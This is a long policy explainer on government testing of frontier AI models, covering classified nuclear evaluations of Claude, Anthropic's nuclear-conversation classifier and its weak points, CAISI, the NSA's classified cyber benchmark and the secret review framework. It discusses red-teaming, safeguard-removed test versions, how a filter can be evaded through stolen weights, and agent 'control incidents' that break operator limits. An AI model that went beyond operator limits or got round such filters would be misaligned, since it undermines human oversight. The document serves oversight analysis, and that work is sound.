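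Agencies can still test models and share results under their ordinary powers or their agreements with companies, and CAISI kept the role that the Commerce Department had given it. Part of the testing programme also moved to Executive Order 14409, issued three days earlier, in which Trump ordered a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with the NSA in a central role. But an NSA official who finds something alarming in a model no longer has a standing instruction from NSM-25 to tell the civilian testers, so whether the testers hear about it may depend more on habit and goodwill.

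### The partnerships in section 4(c)

Section 4(c), NSPM-11's main provision on developers, orders partnerships with willing companies. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop them. The threats it lists include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

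The section lists other help, besides vetting, that these partnerships "may include". Agencies could share threat intelligence, improve the physical and digital security of data centres, and do security research that companies could not do alone. They could also give AI companies technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. Agencies and companies could hold joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

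NSPM-11 does not define red-teaming, so it is hard to tell how much the government would learn from these exercises. Government hackers might try to break into a company's network, which would show how well the company guards its model weights. Or weapons experts might try to get dangerous advice out of its newest model, which would show what the model can do. A company could agree to one and refuse the other and still count as a willing partner.

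Section 4(c) is better than Biden's published text for a developer that wants protection. It lists threat intelligence among the things agencies may offer, where Biden's text had only a general promise. It also mentions vetting for companies' staff, whereas his text mentioned faster clearances only as a way to bring AI experts into government. But "may" applies to the whole list, so an agency could meet the deadline with a partnership that contained very little.

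NSM-25 offered more than its replacement to officials who want to know how capable the next model will be. Under section 4(c) of the replacement, most of the help goes from the government to the company. Agencies will learn about the company's buildings, networks and employees while helping, and perhaps about its models if they test them together. A company that fears theft also has a stronger reason to cooperate than one that Biden had merely invited to submit a model for testing. Over time, that might persuade companies to share more than they would have under the old system. It might also make officials reluctant to ask awkward questions of companies they had promised to protect.

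Contract disputes may also threaten the partnerships. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, including, according to the White House text, to preserve testing arrangements and threat-intelligence sharing. If such an arrangement runs under a contract, a dispute over something else could end it unless the agency head grants a waiver.

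### What followed by December 2026

NSPM-11 promised a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Trump could sign one without telling the public, so its contents and even its existence may stay secret. Other documents due by 3 October are more likely to become public. Security agencies were to write baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing it, then send both to White House officials for review before publication. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to prepare the testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", so some of these could stay secret too.

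Most of the visible activity since June has been in areas that section 4(c) covers, but it is hard to say how much of it NSPM-11 caused. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is missing because it refused or because nobody asked it.

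In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a warning about distillation, the threat named in section 4(c). The agencies identified six Chinese companies and recommended that American developers share intelligence with one another, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Because the warning was public, developers' staff without clearances could read and act on it.

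CAISI has also kept working with the security agencies. On 16 October, it published advice with CISA and the NSA (2026) on handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center had become its Super Intelligence Security Center. Both names follow from the September order on official terminology, which ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes.

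The advice contains ten voluntary practices, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, does something significant that breaks the limits its operator set. The practices run from preparing for such incidents to reporting them. The Commerce Department was still working with the NSA despite its absence from NSPM-11, whatever the agencies' legal reasons for cooperating.

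The intelligence agencies have been reorganising, which ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) presents as a response to Trump's memorandum. The CIA, for example, has a new Office of Corporate Partnerships, which is meant to be its single contact for companies and has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

The link to the memorandum is less clear at the NSA, which is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Sources told Matishak (2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*) that the aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. The reorganisation also complicated section 4(c), because the NSA's director started a 30-day clock for the changes in early September, so they overlapped with the last weeks before the partnerships were due. The future of the agency's Cybersecurity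 Collaboration Center, its main office for working with private companies on security, was also unclear.

On 4 October, the day after that deadline, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force will contact AI companies, among many other groups, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026).

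A developer with information for the government can now take it to the Commerce Department's centre, the NSA, the CIA's new office or Clayton's task force. NSPM-11 asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", but does not order them to share what they learn. A company could therefore give its fullest account to the office it finds easiest to deal with. Under NSM-25, agencies at least had to send their test results to the same place.

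Some of the most useful information still reaches the government because a company decides to share it. In early December 2026 the NSA told agencies with national security systems to strengthen their encryption after discoveries by frontier AI companies, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Two days before the advisory, Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", although it and two other government bodies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread danger. Neither president's memorandum required the companies to share their discoveries.

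## How are AI models tested with classified material?

American officials have tested AI models with classified material since at least April 2024. The most publicly documented case concerns nuclear weapons.

### Why some tests need secrets

Testers can check most dangerous knowledge against published sources. If a model explains how a known virus spreads, a biologist can check the answer. Nuclear weapon design is harder to test because the correct answers are Restricted Data. A physicist without a clearance can tell whether a model's answer breaks the laws of physics, but not whether the dimensions it gives would produce a working bomb.

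OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested o1, a model it released in December 2024. It used no classified information or Restricted Data in the tests, and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It concluded from unclassified information that o1 with its safeguards on could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

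Test questions can be as sensitive as their answers. Weapon designers know which problems are hard and which mistakes make a device fail, so a list of twenty good questions from them would show an outsider what to focus on. Even one question could reveal that a particular material or shape matters.

Testers also can't give a company its model's graded answers. If the company has a record of what the model said, learning that an answer was right would leave it with a weapon-design detail that government experts have confirmed. Testers therefore have to find another way to tell the company what to fix.

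### The nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing how Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could be misused. Anthropic had released the model to the public the month before.

The specialists could not type secret questions into a commercial internet service, so they needed access to the model in a secure environment. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs separate cloud systems for classified work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one. If the agency kept the model on an isolated network, as top secret work normally requires, Anthropic would have seen only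 what the agency chose to share.

The NNSA's staff then red-teamed the model to find out whether someone could use it to develop a weapon. Anthropic announced the project in November 2024, seven months after it began. By then the agency was testing the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

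Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 4 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shares only high-level metrics and guidance from its tests with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it, but does not name the level. The list seems more likely to have been unclassified than secret, because Anthropic's engineers later built it into software that runs on the company's ordinary systems.

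Anthropic learned from the list what weapons experts worry about, but not how its models had performed. The agency might have wanted a filter as a precaution, so the list isn't evidence that Claude had given away anything secret.

### The nuclear filter

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It is a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

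The NNSA could not release its secret questions and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

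In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Anthropic concluded that the filter would not flag legitimate teaching, medical or research discussions, but the results do not fully support that conclusion.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These misses were 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of roughly 300. A filter that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of flagging none of those 80.

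Even a small false-alarm rate matters in real use, because most people who ask about nuclear weapons are students, journalists or worried citizens. If ten out of 10,000 such conversations were dangerous, a filter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 100 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a rare danger has the same problem.

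The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors by adding a step that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show they were harmless.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts without knowing that it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though employees imitating a weapons programme may be easier to spot than a real programme that hides its purpose. The classifier does not measure what the model knows. It only screens what people ask, so it would not help if someone stole the model weights and ran Claude on their own machines.

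Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. A filter may be the most useful result a company can get from a classified test, because its engineers can build and improve the filter without learning the secrets behind it.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

OpenAI's best-known testing work with a nuclear weapons laboratory was about biology, and neither side's announcement suggests that it involved classified material. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people with practical laboratory work (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-4 gave people what Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) called a "mild uplift" in finding information that could lead to a biological threat. But that research covered only written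 tasks, and someone who can describe a laboratory technique may still be unable to perform it.

The new study was meant to have experts and novices carry out ordinary lab procedures, such as putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge. Participants could show GPT-4o their equipment through a camera and ask it what had gone wrong. The researchers hoped that measuring how much the model improved participants' accuracy and task completion would show how much it might help with more dangerous work.

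Harmless stand-ins work for biology because making medicines and making weapons involve many of the same techniques. They also let researchers without clearances take part and make results easier to publish. However, someone must judge whether growing a harmless microbe is a good guide to growing a deadly one. That judgement may depend on classified knowledge of past weapons programmes, even if the laboratory work is unclassified.

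OpenAI has since listed these evaluations among its achievements with the national laboratories. It also notes that Los Alamos published a report on OpenAI's o1-preview model in October 2024. In a separate project, the laboratory installed OpenAI's models for its own research, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances took part.

### The government's civilian testers

No single agency has all the expertise these tests need, which is why the AI Safety Institute set up its interagency task force in November 2024. The institute chairs this Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose first members included the NSA and ten national laboratories, one of them Pacific Northwest, as PNNL (2024) announced. Its subjects range from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. More than ten agencies were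 taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

The taskforce is useful for classified testing because its members know secrets that the civilian testers don't. A weapons laboratory can supply people who know the right answers, while the institute, now called CAISI, has contacts with the companies and experience testing models. It is less clear how much CAISI, as chair, can learn from its members' secret tests, since Trump cancelled NSM-25's requirement that agencies send it their results.

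CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and they covered major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

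The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST. This shows that the companies have accepted the possibility of classified tests, but not how often they have taken place, and the figure of 40 doesn't separate classified tests from open ones. CAISI's formal job is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. In classified work, it probably acts more as an organiser than an examiner.

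Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a model refuses to write a cyberattack, testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could write one. That ability matters because thieves might steal the weights and remove the refusals, or users might persuade the model to comply. To find out how well the safeguards work, testers also have to examine the normal version.

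Good access has not given CAISI much influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, only days before the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, restricted foreign access to the model, but the findings apparently had little effect on the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

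### Did officials stop CAISI from publishing?

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Its unnamed sources identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* quotes the White House's reply that "numerous agencies" contribute to the president's AI agenda. The reply neither confirmed nor denied the instruction to CAISI.

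Later accounts mostly support the report. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter is reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. According to the story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials also described a request for CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

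But CAISI still published some work. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and six days later a joint study with UK AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October it published advice on incidents involving AI agents. These publications are consistent with a halt that covered American models but allowed reports on Chinese ones and general guidance, though no published order sets out such a rule.

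The Kimi K3 study shows what the public could learn under such a rule. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results for the Chinese model, which completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Readers can see that American models are considerably better at breaking into networks, but they can't learn from the headline findings which model did best or what its developer should change.

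Officials may have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but those reasons also apply to Chinese models, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its safeguards. The different treatment looks more like a choice about whose weaknesses to publicize than a consistent rule based on danger.

Some people think moving CAISI closer to the White House would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Either way, the centre is in a weak position, with $10 million a year and no permanent director.

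### Britain's testers

Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has clearer links to intelligence agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

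These links would make classified testing easy to arrange, but they don't show how much of it takes place, which secrets the testers use, or whether the companies get the results. Britain has published nothing about its secret tests comparable to the account of the NNSA's work on Claude. The institute publishes some of its other results, and the Kimi K3 study used a mixture of public and private tests, with no mention of classified ones.

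Transformer also found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI, but none discovered by CAISI. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, so it may find more. But CAISI could also have given its results to the companies privately. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether CAISI found nothing or is not allowed to discuss what it found.

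### What a classified test cannot show

A test result applies to the version tested. During the NNSA's pilot on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic released an upgraded version in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The agency could test each new model, but installing it on a classified network and writing up the results take time. A developer can also make an existing model more useful to an attacker without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to new tools or letting it work for longer.

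Failure in a test is also much weaker evidence than success. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and testers might then report that it couldn't carry out the attack. An attacker who ran the same model a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

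People may also find better ways to draw out an ability after the test, such as extra training or splitting a task between several copies of the model. Secrecy makes these methods harder for the government to anticipate. The company's engineers are often the best at getting results from their own model, but clearance rules can keep them out of a test involving Restricted Data. A model on an isolated network may also lack the internet access and software it would have in ordinary use.

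Tests can also exaggerate danger. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. Success there shows that a model can attack small, poorly defended systems, but it is weaker evidence that the model could attack a bank or a power company.

Testers can't evaluate a model they don't have. Meta was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026, and developers with agreements can still decide what to submit and when. The government can download an open-weight model and test it on an isolated network without anyone's permission. However, it can't safely put classified questions to a model that a Chinese company keeps only on its own servers, because the company would receive the questions.

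## How does the NSA's classified benchmark work?

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump left developers to decide whether to send CAISI a model and which version to send. He also told officials to build a classified benchmark to measure the danger of hacking, and gave the NSA the main say over it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets testers compare models.

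### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Homeland Security Department (through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Trump required only the benchmark to be classified.

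The benchmark supports a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which allows them to share nothing.

Trump then wrote that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA Director. Read strictly, the phrase covers the decision about where the threshold lies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) follows the usual reading, in which it also covers the decision about each model. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes the Director's power to include deciding when to share assessments. The Director may well hold all three powers. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, but Trump did not require him to follow their advice.

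Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can let officials use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers have it.

In the text, the review comes up to 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often say only "before release." Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. Trump also did not say what should happen if officials find something alarming.

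Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but officials keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, for example, used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The table shows how this hypothetical model would move through the procedure, based on the text of the order and press reports about the framework.

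| Step | What the company knows | What the government knows | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs its own tests | Its own results, but not the NSA's tasks or threshold | Little, unless the company has briefed officials | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| It asks whether the model is covered | What it has told officials and what access it has given | That the model exists, and what the company says about it | Nothing |
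| The NSA runs the benchmark | Perhaps some of the activity, if the model runs on its servers | The tasks, the model's answers and its score | Nothing |
| The Director decides | Probably the answer; the score only if officials choose to share it | The score, the threshold and the reasons | Nothing |
| Officials have access for up to 30 days | The terms of access and any findings officials pass on | Whatever their tests show | Nothing, unless the company mentions the review |
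| Trusted partners get the model | Which partners officials have cleared | The partners and the reasons for choosing them | Perhaps that the release is limited |
| The company releases the model | How customers use it | How it compares with earlier models on the benchmark | The model and the company's own safety report, but not the score or threshold |

The rule for deciding which scores meet the threshold can matter as much as the tasks, and outsiders don't know what kind of rule the NSA uses. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 30 per cent of its attempts. It would not be covered if the NSA required success in more than half of attempts, but it would have an 83 per cent chance of being covered if the NSA required at least one success in five attempts. Counting a single success may be closer to the real danger, because attackers can keep trying, but it would cover many more models.

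A company that submits several models can start to work out where the threshold is. If officials cover one model and clear another, the threshold probably lies between them. Large developers release models often, so they will learn this faster than a newcomer submitting its first.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that companies can choose whether to hand over access but not whether they get the label, because the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. But the agency generally needs a company's help to test an unreleased model, so labeling one depends on cooperation too. The label carries no duties under the order, but officials could cite it when using other powers.

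The White House said in June that it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation, PBS reported. Two months later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all of them, according to DiMolfetta. The agency has a practical reason for this, since it can't tell which models are above the threshold without also measuring some below it.

### The unpublished framework

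On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, which also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The only reason the official gave for not publishing the framework was that the White House doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. The official did not claim that publishing it would endanger anyone. The next day, three unnamed sources said there was no plan to publish it and that only companies taking part would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

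White House staff went through the framework with companies that same day, 4 August. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to unnamed sources cited in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Another unnamed source, cited in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

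Reporters also learned most of what they know about the contents from unnamed people. By these accounts, the framework applies to models that are closed-source (the company keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It is also unclear how this definition fits with the NSA's threshold, which Trump described only in terms of cyber capabilities.

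The White House told developers that open-weight models were outside the programme, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The order does not stop the NSA from measuring open-weight models. But leaving them out of early review is odd on security grounds, because a company can restrict a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

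Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. This makes the test more realistic, since the government examines roughly what customers will get. But it also limits what officials learn about the future, because a series of early checkpoints could show them how quickly a model was improving months before its release.

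During the review, officials would reportedly hold the model in high-security environments and log access to it in detail. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the framework would cover companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most rules do not. The phrase could also refer to government employees, because Trump asked for protections against insider risk when officials have access to a model.

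Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the White House accepted a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep running A/B tests without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.

### Which models have gone through a review?

Government reviews began before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that officials had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving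 access customer by customer". OpenAI fully released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The clearest case since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Altman confirmed in September that the company had submitted the model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even say whether the company took part. The public knows about Astra's review because Altman chose to talk about it, and there may have been other reviews.

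Anthropic seems to have followed a similar path with Mythos 5.1, which it released only to a group of American organisations, saying it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The same month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The report, which enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays in Greek, quotes an unnamed senior official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, though it tested Astra before release. If the official described the policy accurately, a developer has to go through the American review, which is voluntary on paper, before it can work with an ally's testers.

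Some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records but allows agencies to withhold certain kinds. The first 132 pages arrived within two weeks, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything in them blacked out.

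On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found in a narrower search. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. The government had to supply a list describing the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised that list. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September that identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

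These 28 messages support Altman's account. From 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and more than five weeks before the framework was finished, officials were telling labs which organisations they had cleared. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that the companies put forward customers and officials decided which ones could have the model early. The published summary omits the names of the companies, models and partners, and whether officials turned anyone down.

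By early November the framework's text was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. No developer is known to have publicly disputed an NSA finding. A developer that wanted to do so might first need permission to reveal the finding, which could itself be classified.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

Secrecy keeps a test useful. If developers know the questions, they can train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and its score will then overstate what it can do. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely shared tests. Publishing a cyber benchmark may also show attackers which techniques work. If the NSA's benchmark includes software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, publishing its tasks would help attackers exploit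 them.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. Scale's own chemistry benchmark, built with CAISI, shows how much a tester can disclose while keeping the questions private. Scale has said that there are 600 questions, what areas they cover, who checked them, and that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. A model can't train on any of that. Scale also kept its questions private without classifying them. Classification gives stronger protection, backed by criminal penalties, but it keeps uncleared engineers from learning where their own model did badly.

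Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, but it has little reason to cheat while the review is voluntary and it can decline. That would change if officials began attaching restrictions to the label.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment period that usually precedes a federal standard. A company can ask whether its model is covered, but only after it has spent the money on training, and by then it may have promised customers a launch date. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the order overall but worried about its vague description of how models are chosen.

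Mistakes are a bigger worry than uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. A threshold that is too low would delay harmless models, and one that is too high would let dangerous ones through, but the public wouldn't notice either mistake. The federation proposes having government-funded research centres with cleared staff check the NSA's work without publishing it.

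On balance, the NSA should keep the tasks secret but explain the threshold in much more detail. It could plainly describe the kind of attack a covered model can carry out and how often it must succeed. Officials have already published similar details about the Chinese model Kimi K3. If that was safe, describing the threshold this way probably would be too.

### Should the framework be secret?

The arguments about cheating and attackers hardly apply to the framework, which Trump described as a set of procedures for asking whether a model is covered, protecting a company's secrets and choosing partners. A hacker would gain little from knowing that a review lasts up to 30 days. Some details deserve protection, such as where officials store the models and who a company's customers are, but officials could redact those and publish the rest.

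The government's reasons have also changed. In August the White House official treated the framework as unclassified. In October officials withheld it partly as classified, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the test for Top Secret. If parts of it were already classified in August, company staff at the meeting would have needed clearances to see them. They may have had clearances, or officials may have described only the unclassified parts. Officials may also have classified the document after the meeting, which Executive Order 13526 permits under stricter conditions even once someone has requested it. The October letter does not show which of these happened.

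A better argument for keeping the scheme private is that it is new. Officials may want to change the terms as they learn, and companies may speak more frankly about their weaknesses if they aren't negotiating in public. But the government often publishes draft rules and revises them later, and it can publish the rules of a review while protecting what companies say in it.

Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported. The known facts don't establish that officials can block a release, but they do show that officials clear customers one by one, which is a large part of what a licensing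 office would do.

A company deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what happens if it refuses and whether it can challenge a decision. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an explanation of any appeal process and an unclassified answer within 30 days. The companies at the meeting may have heard the answers, but developers that weren't invited have to guess, as do hospitals and banks that want to become trusted partners.

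## What threat intelligence do governments give developers?

Governments often know more than AI developers about security threats, whereas in a model review the company holds most of the information and officials ask for it. A developer can see a strange login on its own network, but it can't read a foreign spy service's messages or compare its logs with its rivals'. Intelligence agencies can sometimes do both. American officials have promised since 2024 to share what they learn, but there is little public evidence of specific warnings to individual AI companies.

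### How a secret reaches a company

An agency with a classified warning can brief a company's cleared staff, make a one-off disclosure to an executive without a clearance, or write a version that leaves out the sources. The agency that collected the information normally decides which, so the FBI has to get the NSA to approve the wording before passing on something the NSA intercepted.

In Executive Order 13636 of 2013, President Obama told agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets and send them to those targets quickly. A stricter 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires an agency that learns of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone to warn the intended victim, with some exceptions, but it does not cover plans to steal model weights.

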